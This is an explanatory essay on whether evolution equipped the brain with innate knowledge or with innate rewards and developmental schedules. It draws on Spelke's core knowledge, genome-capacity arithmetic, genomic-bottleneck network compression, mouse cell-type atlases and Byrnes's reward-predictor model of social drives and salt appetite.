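# What evolution gave the brain: innate knowledge, or innate rewards and developmental schedules

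## What are the two accounts of what evolution supplied?

Before they start school, children pick up a language, a working sense of how objects and people behave, and many of their society's customs, and adults deliberately teach them only a small part of it. Part of the explanation must be what children inherit, since a kitten in the same house hears the same speech and learns no grammar. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what the inheritance consists of. According to the knowledge account, evolution supplied information about the world, so the infant brain already represents something about objects, places and people when it first encounters them. According to the reward account, evolution mostly supplied signals that mark situations as good or bad, together with a timetable for when the senses and brain regions mature, and a general-purpose learning system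 works out the rest.

On the knowledge account, a baby comes to recognise the people who look after it because it began with some representation of faces, or of the beings who have them, and only had to learn the details. On the reward account, the baby began with something much cruder, such as the detector that Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) describe in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, which responds to two dots above a horizontal line. This detector cannot tell one person from another, or a person from some electrical sockets. But if it turns the baby's eyes towards whatever sets it off, or triggers a reward when it fires, the baby collects thousands of examples of faces. A learning system that started with no information about faces can then learn from these examples what faces have in common and how they differ.

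That learning would happen in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles most complex perception and thought. The rewards would come from two older regions, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and other basic needs. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. Its upper part contains the superior colliculus, a visual centre separate from the cortex.

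Elizabeth Spelke, the Harvard developmental psychologist who has done most to build the knowledge account, has revised her definition of "innate" in response to criticism. *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) defines a cognitive system as innate if it is present and working when the infant first gets usable information about the things it applies to. An ability that appears at four months could therefore be innate, if the infant had no such information before then. An ability can also be learned before birth. For example, newborns respond differently to speech in different languages because they have been listening in the womb. Innate knowledge, then, is information about the world that the brain holds without having learned it from experience of the thing concerned.

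A prior is broader than innate knowledge and includes anything built into a learner before its data arrive that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. Innate knowledge of objects would be a prior, but so would a general preference for simple patterns, which concerns no particular subject. A generic learner is a learning system whose rules are not specific to one subject, so its content comes from its inputs and training signals.

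Reward is the score that inherited circuitry gives to an animal's situation, good for warm milk and bad for cold skin. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A baby who calms down at the sight of the bottle has begun to learn one. A loss function, which Marblestone and colleagues call a "cost function", is the quantity that training reduces, such as the gap between what a network predicted and what happened next. A reward is a single number, so the learner must find out by trial and error which of its many connections were responsible. A prediction error can supply a separate correction for every output, which usually makes learning much faster.

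### Five places where an inheritance could sit

Marblestone's later essay in the magazine Asterisk divides modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. An animal has two further resources, its developmental schedule and its habitat, which makes five places where evolution could give a learner an advantage:

1. Starting connections and architecture: which neurons connect to which before learning begins, and how strongly. Ready-made knowledge would sit here, and so would general equipment such as a short-term memory store.
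2. The learning rule: how connections change with activity. One well-established rule strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together.
3. The reward and loss functions: what learning pushes towards.
4. The developmental schedule: the order and timing in which senses, movements and brain plasticity mature. A duckling first stores a template of its parent, and afterwards uses that template to set targets while it learns other skills, such as foraging.
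5. The surroundings that a species can rely on. Indigo buntings, which are migratory songbirds, memorise the constellations while still in the nest and later steer by them. They need to inherit only a disposition to store the pattern at the right age, because the sky will be there to supply it.

In the knowledge account, evolution mainly supplied the brain's starting connections, while in the reward account it mainly supplied reward and loss functions and a developmental schedule. The reward account also depends more on the environment, because a learner that starts without content needs surroundings that reliably provide it. Both accounts require a good learning rule, but a learning rule alone would not explain why a baby becomes an expert on faces rather than on wallpaper.

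### Core knowledge

In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) attributes the speed and flexibility of children's learning to core knowledge and a capacity for language that only humans have. Core knowledge is a set of at least six early systems for representing such things as objects, places and social beings. Spelke contrasts children's learning with two kinds of learning in animals. The first is fast but inflexible. A rat learns to avoid a poisonous food after a single unpleasant meal, and a chick quickly identifies its mother, but the mechanism that finds the mother will not find the way home. Animals can also learn arbitrary connections, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell, but this general process is slow because it requires accumulating evidence that one event reliably predicts another.

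These systems contain less than the word "knowledge" suggests. The object system represents bodies that are solid, hold together and move continuously, but it does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. Spelke (2023) writes in *Précis of What Babies Know* that newborns are acutely sensitive to a direct gaze, yet attend equally to the gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep. So on her account the baby inherits a way of representing beings who share their experiences with one another, rather than a picture of a human face, and has to learn what the beings around it look like.

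Spelke has an evolutionary reason for expecting innate knowledge to be this abstract. Versions of some core systems appear in animals as distant from us as fish, which suggests that they arose in a common ancestor hundreds of millions of years ago. A system that still works in all of that ancestor's descendants can carry only content that is useful in all their different habitats. In Spelke's example, it could include the concept of a plant but hardly that of a coconut. This argument is about what innate knowledge should look like if it exists, and she relies on experiments to show that it does.

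In a commentary on the book, Berke and Jara-Ettinger report two standard explanations for why evolution would have supplied core knowledge: it is difficult to learn from experience, and it helps with learning about the world. Defenders of the reward account can accept that it helps. They have more reason to dispute that it is difficult to learn, because how hard something is to learn depends on the training signals the learner receives.

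### Rewards and timed training signals

Marblestone and colleagues put forward three hypotheses. The first is that the brain optimises loss functions, the second is that these differ between brain areas and change over development, and the third is that the optimisation takes place within pre-existing specialised structures. The argument for the second matters most here. A child receives an enormous amount of raw sensation and very few labelled answers. A generic learner could model the statistics of that sensation, but there is no reason to expect it to learn what a human needs to know in the order a human needs to know it. For instance, the direction of other people's gaze is a faint pattern in what a baby sees, but it matters enormously. Evolution therefore has to find a sequence of loss functions that leads the learner from each stage to the next. Marblestone and colleagues add that this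 "may be much cheaper in biological terms" than specifying the finished solution. This conjecture seems plausible, but they do not measure the biological resources either option requires.

A system trained on examples from a crude detector can end up better than the detector. Marblestone and colleagues illustrate this with a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman. The model has a built-in detector for events in which one thing moves another, and it labels the mover as a probable hand. Those labels train a second detector that recognizes hands by their appearance and a third that recognizes them by their position relative to the body. Because the detectors use different cues, they can improve one another, and together they outperform the built-in detector alone. In 2016, psychologists were still trying to find out whether children learn in a similar way.

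Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has since matched the parts of the reward account to specific brain structures, as Marblestone explains in Asterisk. Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and the hippocampus (important for memory and navigation), and produces little of use at birth. His Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired, and determines what the Learning Subsystem learns from and when. Its rewards have to be for intermediate outcomes, such as food, warmth, play and company, because survival and reproduction come far too late to shape a young animal's behaviour. On this view humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their rewards differ, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

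Byrnes makes a bolder claim than the 2016 paper. In that paper, Marblestone and colleagues propose that loss functions can arise in many parts of the brain, and that the brain also has a good deal of specialised structure for memory, attention and planning. Marblestone clearly admires Byrnes's synthesis, but he acknowledges in Asterisk that its details are far from validated.

### An old dispute, and what would settle the new one

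Nativist philosophers, among them Descartes and Leibniz, held that some ideas or principles belong to the mind from the start. Empiricists such as Locke and Berkeley held that ideas come from experience, though Spelke points out that they accepted innate senses and an innate mechanism for associating one thing with another. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke even allowed that nature gives people a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and denied only that these were innate truths. That puts him close to the modern reward account. As late as the 1960s, most experimental psychologists expected to find innate senses, learned beliefs and nothing in between. Then Eleanor Gibson, Richard Held and others worked out how to test what infants and animals perceive, which made it possible to study the question by experiment.

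A brain can use both kinds of inheritance, and sometimes either kind could supply the same fact, such as that objects persist. Evolution could supply starting connections that keep representing an object after it passes behind a screen. Marblestone and colleagues show that it could instead supply a loss function that penalises representations for changing abruptly. If z(t) is the network's representation at time t, a simple version adds up the squared differences between z(t+1) and z(t), and training reduces the total. A network that represented nothing would score perfectly, so a working version also needs a term that requires the representation to carry some information about the scene. The infant has the ability before it sees any objects if evolution supplies the connections, but only after training if evolution supplies the loss function.

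The accounts overlap in other ways too. The two-dots detector is a small piece of innate knowledge, since it carries information about faces that was not learned from seeing them. Marblestone and colleagues explicitly reject the blank slate. They think even a rich set of loss functions would not produce complex cognition in an unstructured network. Spelke thinks core knowledge exists largely to guide learning. So the sensible question is how much each kind of inheritance contributes in a given domain, and the answer may differ between faces and grammar.

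The best evidence for innate knowledge is competence at the first encounter, and the best way to get it is controlled rearing, because the experimenter knows everything the animal has seen. Spelke describes how Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats in the dark and then put them on a "visual cliff", a platform with a small drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, with glass over both. The rats avoided the deep side on their first exposure to light. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first and began to avoid the deep side over the next few days. The cats cannot have learned this from falling, because every step they had taken on the glass had been safe. But the rats are clearer evidence of innate knowledge, because the cats may have learned something about how to see depth during their days in the light.

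Nobody can raise a human baby this way. A four-month-old in a laboratory has already seen objects and faces for four months, so its success on a test may fit either account.

On the reward account, by contrast, the ability should be missing at first, and what the animal learns should then depend on its experience. A duckling that meets the wrong object at the right moment should treat that object as its parent. But any learner would show this pattern, with or without special rewards. A more specific test is to block the inherited signal while leaving the examples in place. If the animal still learns at the normal rate, it did not need the signal. Delaying the examples would similarly test whether the schedule matters.

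One complication is that brains generate some of their own training data. In mice that have not yet seen anything, spontaneous activity travels from the retina to the superior colliculus in patterns like those a scene produces as an animal moves through it. Spelke suggests that this activity might produce or sharpen innate depth perception, and she suspects that something similar prepares infants for objects. The result would count as innate by her definition, but part of what the mouse inherited would be a training signal and the timing of its delivery, which the reward account emphasises. Competence at the first encounter therefore shows that the brain already had the information, but not how the brain acquired it.

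The other complication is that anatomical evidence could count against Byrnes's version. Knowledge built into the superior colliculus would fit his account, since that structure belongs to his Steering Subsystem, and Spelke cites signs that newborns process moving objects there. Detailed, subject-specific competence in the cortex or hippocampus before any relevant experience would be a real problem, because he assigns both to the Learning Subsystem. Navigation depends on the hippocampus, where "place cells" fire at particular locations, and Spelke cites recordings by Farooq and Dragoi (2019) as evidence that representations of possible routes exist in animals that have never taken any action. If that reading is right, part of the Learning Subsystem starts out with more structure than Byrnes's picture suggests. It is less clear whether that structure is knowledge about places or a general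 scaffold for storing sequences of any kind.

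## How much can a genome specify, and in which parts of the brain?

Anything evolution gave the brain has to reach each new brain through the genome, which is small. Human DNA contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires two bits to specify, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, an article about how much of their neural architecture people can have in common, compares this to an old compact disc. The often-quoted figure of 3 gigabytes is too high because it counts each base pair as a full byte, which can hold four.

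The adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and at least 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A full list of the wiring would name the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes log2(8.6 × 10^10), or about 36 bits, so the list would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) did the same calculation with rounder numbers and put the shortfall at a factor of at least a million. His figures actually give a little under half a million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

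Even a more compact list of connections would not fit in the genome. If every neuron connected only to cells among its 100,000 nearest neighbours, naming each target would take 17 bits, and the list would still be more than 250,000 times too long. Even at one bit per synapse, it would be 16,000 times too long. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

The genome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, is large enough to specify all of the worm's neural wiring. The worm has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds around 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, and Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says that such a genome can work as a lookup table. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, but the human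 brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

So the human genome must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Such rules can be very short. Zador gives the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which lays out a grid of any size. His other example, more useful here, is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That instruction specifies an expert player in a few lines, provided that something carries out the search. The reward account rests on much the same idea. A goal can be a very short description of the behaviour that achieves it, and learning fills in the details.

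The arithmetic shows that the genome could not specify the adult brain's connections individually. Defenders of core knowledge never claimed that it did, so this doesn't settle the dispute in favour of rewards. Spelke proposes a handful of abstract systems, and her account depends on whether a short set of wiring rules can encode that kind of knowledge.

### Compressing a trained network

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects it is beneficial, because a genome with no room for details has to keep whatever is most generally useful. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm with two artificial neural networks. The large network performs a task, such as reading handwritten digits, and the information it uses for the task is stored in its weights, the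 numbers that give the strength of each connection. The small network represents the genome.

Every neuron in the large network has a label, a string of ones and zeros that represents the molecules the neuron carries. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the large network. Comparing the small network to real DNA has some basis in biology, because genes switch one another on and off. *The Genomic Code* (2024) treats the strengths of those interactions as the weights of a network that evolution has trained.

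Shuvaev and colleagues alternate between the two networks. They train the large network briefly on its task, then train the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, which it can do only roughly because it has far fewer parameters. They regenerate the large network from this rough copy and start again, repeating the cycle 500 times for the digits. The aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

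J(G) = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts against it. In practice they chose a size and minimised the error for it. On two standard image tests, where guessing scores 10%, they obtained these results:

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
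|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured a specific pattern of connections and not just a sensible range of strengths. The method also worked for networks that learn from rewards. On the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well from its first episode as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

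None of these ratios comes near 600,000, but they don't need to, because a newborn doesn't need the adult's wiring. Absolute size matters more, and the artificial genome that gives 94% accuracy on digits has 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the human genome's capacity. Nobody knows how compactly a genome could encode the expectation that objects are solid and persist, and reading digits is a poor guide. But lack of space looks like a weak reason to think that evolution couldn't have supplied that expectation. Animals also provide some direct evidence that genomes can hold elaborate instructions. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and layouts, and Zador points out that pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

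One serious limitation is that the algorithm passes the results of learning back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, after the discredited theory that parents pass on what they acquire during life. Real evolution works only through which animals survive and breed. The experiment therefore shows that small genomes with built-in competence exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, and finds generated weights that perform as well as directly trained ones and are far more compressible. It too uses gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, and leaves evolutionary search to future work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant that stores a range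 of likely values for each weight instead of a single value, and holds up better at high compression.

The other limitation bears more directly on the knowledge account. The compressed photograph network began well ahead of a blank one but then improved at exactly the rate a blank network would have from the same level, which surprised Shuvaev and colleagues. Core knowledge is supposed to explain both what children can do at the start and why they learn quickly, but in this experiment the head start did not come with faster learning.

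The tests of transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A network generated for digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than a blank network, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. But the genome trained on photographs helped with reading house numbers as much as the complete set of trained weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. In a test that transferred only the first two layers, which detect simple visual features, the compressed version learned faster than the uncompressed one. The last two layers were specific to the photographs and slowed learning. This fits Spelke's expectation that inherited knowledge should be abstract, at least when the original task is rich enough to have something general in it.

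### Where the neuron types are

Neurons develop into different types by switching on different sets of genes, and those genes influence what each neuron connects to. If a region contains many distinct types, evolution has presumably produced many separate genetic instructions for it. Counting types might therefore give a clue to which parts of the brain the genome specifies in most detail.

Two studies published in December 2023 measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells across the whole mouse brain, then grouped cells with similar profiles. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,998 groups, 97% of them neurons. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. The midbrain, pons and medulla together make up the brainstem. *A high-resolution transcriptomic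 and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 groups, 5,205 of them neurons, and again the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most. The cortex and its close relatives, including the hippocampus, had an intermediate number, although they take up 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major division.

Chen and Macosko (2026), who both worked on the Langlieb atlas, propose an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They plot the number of cell types in each region (T) against its number of neurons (N) and fit a power law, T = aN^b. In the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, the exponent b is below one, so the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of nuclei deep in the forebrain), b is above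 one, so types increase faster than neurons. In the text, they describe the exponents as "sublinear" and "superlinear" but don't give values.

They interpret the first pattern as a sign of a learning system, which evolution enlarges by making more copies of the same units. They interpret the second as a sign of a steering system, which needs separate machinery for each drive and reflex. Copying could explain how the cortex of human ancestors grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only six million years.

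This is Byrnes's division of the brain. Chen and Macosko thank him for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and for help with the writing, so their interpretation isn't independent support for his theory. The cell counts don't depend on his theory, and two atlases agree on the broad pattern.

It also goes beyond what the counts show. If someone redraws the map to merge two equally large areas of cortex, the merged area has twice as many neurons but hardly any more cell types, because the two areas share most of them. Merging two brainstem nuclei that share no types doubles both numbers. The difference in exponents is therefore largely another way of saying that cortical areas reuse the same cell types while brainstem nuclei mostly have their own. That difference is real, but it doesn't show what the types are for.

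Some details in Yao and colleagues' atlas fit poorly with the picture of a uniform cortex and a brainstem full of highly specialised parts. The neuron types in the hypothalamus and brainstem resemble one another more closely than those in the cortex do. There are many of them partly because each type occupies a small territory. A single area of cortex contains more types, mixed together, than many individual nuclei of the hypothalamus or brainstem.

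Even if many cell types do indicate a lot of inherited content, that content need not be rewards. Chen and Macosko themselves give the example of swallowing, which requires a circuit in the medulla to coordinate dozens of muscles in the head and keep food out of the airway. Reflexes like this must account for some of the brainstem's cell-type diversity, and they are neither reward signals nor knowledge of objects and people. Some of the midbrain's diversity could even reflect knowledge, if the crude face detector is in the superior colliculus.

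A small number of cell types also doesn't show that a region has inherited little. The information in a circuit depends on which neurons connect to which, and a few types can connect in a great many ways. Genes may need molecular differences between neurons to wire them selectively, but the cell counts could miss those differences. In the model of Shuvaev and colleagues, for instance, each neuron needs its own label. Both atlases describe adult mice, and molecules that guided wiring before birth may have disappeared by then. Labels can also vary smoothly from place to place, in which case sorting cells into discrete types could miss them.

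### How interchangeable is cortex?

Chen and Macosko hold that what a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on its inputs and training data. The best-known evidence comes from ferrets, which are born so immature that the nerve fibres from their eyes are still growing towards their targets. Starting in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets to remove the usual targets of these fibres, along with the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex received visual signals instead of sound signals.

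When the ferrets grew up, many neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, and were arranged in a map of these angles. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur later rewired only one side of the brain in some ferrets. They used the normal side to teach the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light then reached only the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they had been taught to respond to lights.

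It would be very surprising for the ferrets' auditory cortex to form a map of line angles if it came with detailed wiring that suited it only to sound. But the map was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it, so the tissue wasn't fully interchangeable. Zador similarly observes that in ordinary brains, visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, with idiosyncrasies in each. A map of line angles is also a modest achievement, since simple activity-dependent rules can produce one in a model. The ferrets are good evidence that early sensory cortex learns its basic features from whatever signals it receives, but much weaker evidence about whether some other region starts with a representation of objects or people.

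The genome marks out at least some areas of the cortex before signals from the senses arrive. In the embryo, molecules spread from the edges of the cortical sheet and set up gradients of gene activity across it. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added one of these molecules, FGF8, to the cortex of mouse embryos. Extra FGF8 at the front pushed the boundaries between areas backwards, and a new source at the back could produce a second, partial copy of the area that represents the whiskers.

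A few overlapping gradients can do this with little genetic information, since together they can give every cell an approximate address. In Shuvaev and colleagues' digit network, the label of each input neuron similarly encodes its position in the image. Traces of such addresses may survive into adulthood. Yao and colleagues found several genes that are active across wide regions but vary in local gradients, including Nr2f1, which helps lay out the cortical areas in the embryo.

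Gradients of this kind could determine which inputs reach each area and adjust how that area learns, and Chen and Macosko allow for such adjustments. In principle, the gradients could also guide more detailed wiring. No experiment has shown that they build in anything as specific as the expectation that a hidden object still exists, but if they did, a count of adult cell types would probably not reveal it.

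## How could innate rewards guide a generic learner?

On the reward account, inherited rewards have to guide a cortex that starts with very little content. This is easy to picture for a taste or a pain, because a nerve from the tongue or skin can run to circuitry that assigns it a value. But people also work for admiration, and they fear spiders they have only heard about. The cortex has to learn what spiders and admiration are, and the neurons that come to represent them may differ from one brain to the next. The genome therefore can't specify which neurons should trigger a reward.

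### Learning from prediction errors

The standard theory of reward learning is built on the reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal was in, s′ is the one it has just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V is the value function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step the animal adjusts V(s) by a small fraction of δ.

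Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. At first V is zero everywhere, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions the tone has a value of 1. The juice then produces no error (1 + 0 − 1), but the tone, which comes without warning, produces an error of 1 (0 + 1 − 0). If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the burst moved to the signal, and if no juice followed, the neurons briefly fired below their usual rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the prediction error δ behaves the same way. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) later tested whether dopamine causes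 the learning. A rat that already expects sugar after one signal normally learns little about a second signal presented with it, because the sugar is no surprise. But when Steinberg's team stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal.

The animal learns V from experience, but r has to come from inherited circuitry, much of which appears to be in the hypothalamus. In the early 1950s Bengt Andersson injected tiny amounts of concentrated salt solution into the hypothalamus of goats, and the goats drank large amounts of water. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to switch on a group of hypothalamic hunger neurons in well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat within minutes, without training. Sternson's group later found that mice avoid flavours and places they have experienced while these neurons were active.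 So the neurons both trigger eating and produce a signal that the animal learns from.

The reward for a given food has to change with the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* handles this by adding a drive function, D, which measures how far the body is from its balanced state. In the simplest version, the reward is the reduction in D, so salt is rewarding only if the body is short of it. Dopamine neurons in rats behave as this predicts. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that their activity dropped below its normal level when a rat tasted strong salt solution. After the rat had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

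### How could a reward depend on an idea?

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in a 2025 interview that it was "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". He found the desire for food that smells good easy to explain, because the genome could connect smell sensors to dopamine neurons. But no sensor detects whether others think well of a person. A large part of the brain has to work that out, yet evolution somehow made people care about it.

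Sutskever considered whether evolution rewards activity at a fixed location in the cortex. He rejected the idea because some people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

Byrnes calls this difficulty a "symbol grounding problem" in his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). If the brain learns its whole understanding of the world, that understanding is a large data structure without labels. One state of that structure represents an insult and has to trigger the right innate reaction.

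Marblestone uses a spider to explain Byrnes's solution in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A crude detector fires. The superior colliculus gets its own signals from the eyes, and inherited circuitry there responds to anything small, dark and high-contrast that moves quickly towards the body.
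2. The person flinches. Neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem set off the reaction, and the flinch counts as a negative reward.
3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. This predictor receives signals from the cortex, including whichever neurons have come to represent spiders.
4. Every flinch corrects the predictor. It strengthens its connections from neurons that were active just before a flinch.
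5. The predictor can now set off the reaction by itself. When somebody says there is a spider on a person's back, the word activates the spider neurons in the cortex, and these activate the predictor. The person shudders, although the crude detector has seen nothing.

The amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in the brain, belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, while the detector and the flinch circuit belong to the Steering Subsystem. In the simplest version of such a predictor, its output p is a weighted sum of the activity c of the cortical neurons that feed it:

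p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

If f is the flinch signal a moment later, each weight wᵢ changes by α(f − p)cᵢ, where α is the learning rate. The learning rule finds which of the n neurons represent spiders, so the genome only has to specify the detector, the flinch circuit and a predictor that receives plenty of signals from the cortex. The brain would need a separate predictor for each important reaction, and the large number of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem would at least make that possible.

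Like the built-in detector in Ullman's model of hand recognition, the spider detector only has to provide training examples. It will sometimes respond to a centipede and miss a motionless spider, but the predictor can draw on the cortex's much richer categories.

If a person is planning dinner when the spider appears, the predictor should learn to link the flinch to dinner. To prevent this, the forum version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider before the predictor learns. Byrnes also suggests that the predictor stops learning whenever attention is on imagined scenes instead of what the eyes see. This could also explain why the reaction lasts. If the predictor kept learning during harmless conversations about spiders, each one would count as a failed prediction and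 weaken the link.

### From spiders to admiration

Byrnes uses the same parts to explain human social drives. Inherited detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and together they switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the species). Predictors then extend the signal to people who aren't in the room.

The harder step is finding out what the other person feels. In his proposal, a predictor first learns from a person's own body how the cortex represents stress or pleasure. When the conspecific signal comes on, attention shifts away from the person's own bodily sensations, and for a fraction of a second the cortex represents whatever feelings fit the person in view. If a colleague looks tense, the predictor's output indicates stress, and because the conspecific signal is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat that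 stress as the colleague's.

A further circuit turns this into a reward. In rough form, it is

reward = a × k × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, k runs from negative for an enemy to positive for a friend, and a is how much seems to be at stake. A friend's distress makes the product negative, which gives compassion. An enemy's distress makes it positive, which gives spite.

The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers of the conspecific signal, and when Zoe makes eye contact with someone, she is usually thinking about them. The circuit in that person's brain is therefore most active when it matters how Zoe feels about them, so they learn to seek her approval in particular. The genome would not need to encode a concept of reputation. If this is right, it answers Sutskever's question.

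Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the predictors as solid, but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. The animal evidence he cites is also weak. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only when they are on friendly terms with it. He concedes that they may simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, in which case they wouldn't need to represent its feelings. The proposal is useful because it shows that a few inherited parts could produce a desire for admiration, for which Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis, but it isn't yet evidence that human brains contain those parts.

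### The salt-deprived rats

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides the best experimental case for something like a trained predictor. The researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Touching the levers did not change what the rats received. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

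After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together produce the brain signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the levers appeared again, without any solution, and the rats went to the salt lever the first time they saw it. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

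Later that day the rats tasted the salt solution again, and they showed signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips, 40 times as often as on any previous day. In their home cages they drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml normally. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less and partly repelled them again, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

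The prediction-error equation can't explain this if the rat learns values only from rewards it has received. Every experience with the salt lever had been bad, so V should have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt in its new condition and enjoyed it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which Robinson and Berridge use to interpret their result, adds a factor κ for the current state of the body and brain. In simplified form, the motivation that a cue produces is

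Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is now the value the animal has previously learned for the cue. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the old value stands. A large enough κ makes a negative value positive.

But a general increase in κ would also have made the control lever attractive, and the rats still ignored it, so something in the brain must have linked the salt lever specifically to saltiness. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and attribute the change to a sensory memory of the taste rather than a memory of how good or bad it had been.

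*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an early essay that Byrnes has since marked as out of date, proposes that a trained predictor could supply that link. Signals from the taste buds train the predictor to recognise when salt is coming, so the sight of the lever activates it. An innate circuit then produces a reward if the predictor is active and the body is short of salt. The rat has to learn that the lever predicts salt, but it doesn't have to learn that salt is good when its body needs it.

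Byrnes also considered a simpler design, in which the cortex earns a reward for sending a "salt" signal whenever the rat tastes salt. He came to doubt it because the cortex could learn to send the signal whenever the rat felt salt-deprived, whether or not it was thinking about salt. He later placed the salt predictor in a circuit that joins part of the cortex to the striatum, instead of in the amygdala.

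The experiment used few animals, but the effect was large and nearly every rat showed it. It is good evidence that an innate need can act on a learned association without new experience of the reward. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a brain that imagined the taste of salt and then evaluated it with its reward circuitry would produce the same behavior. Byrnes doubts that the brain can run its whole reward calculation on imagined events, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

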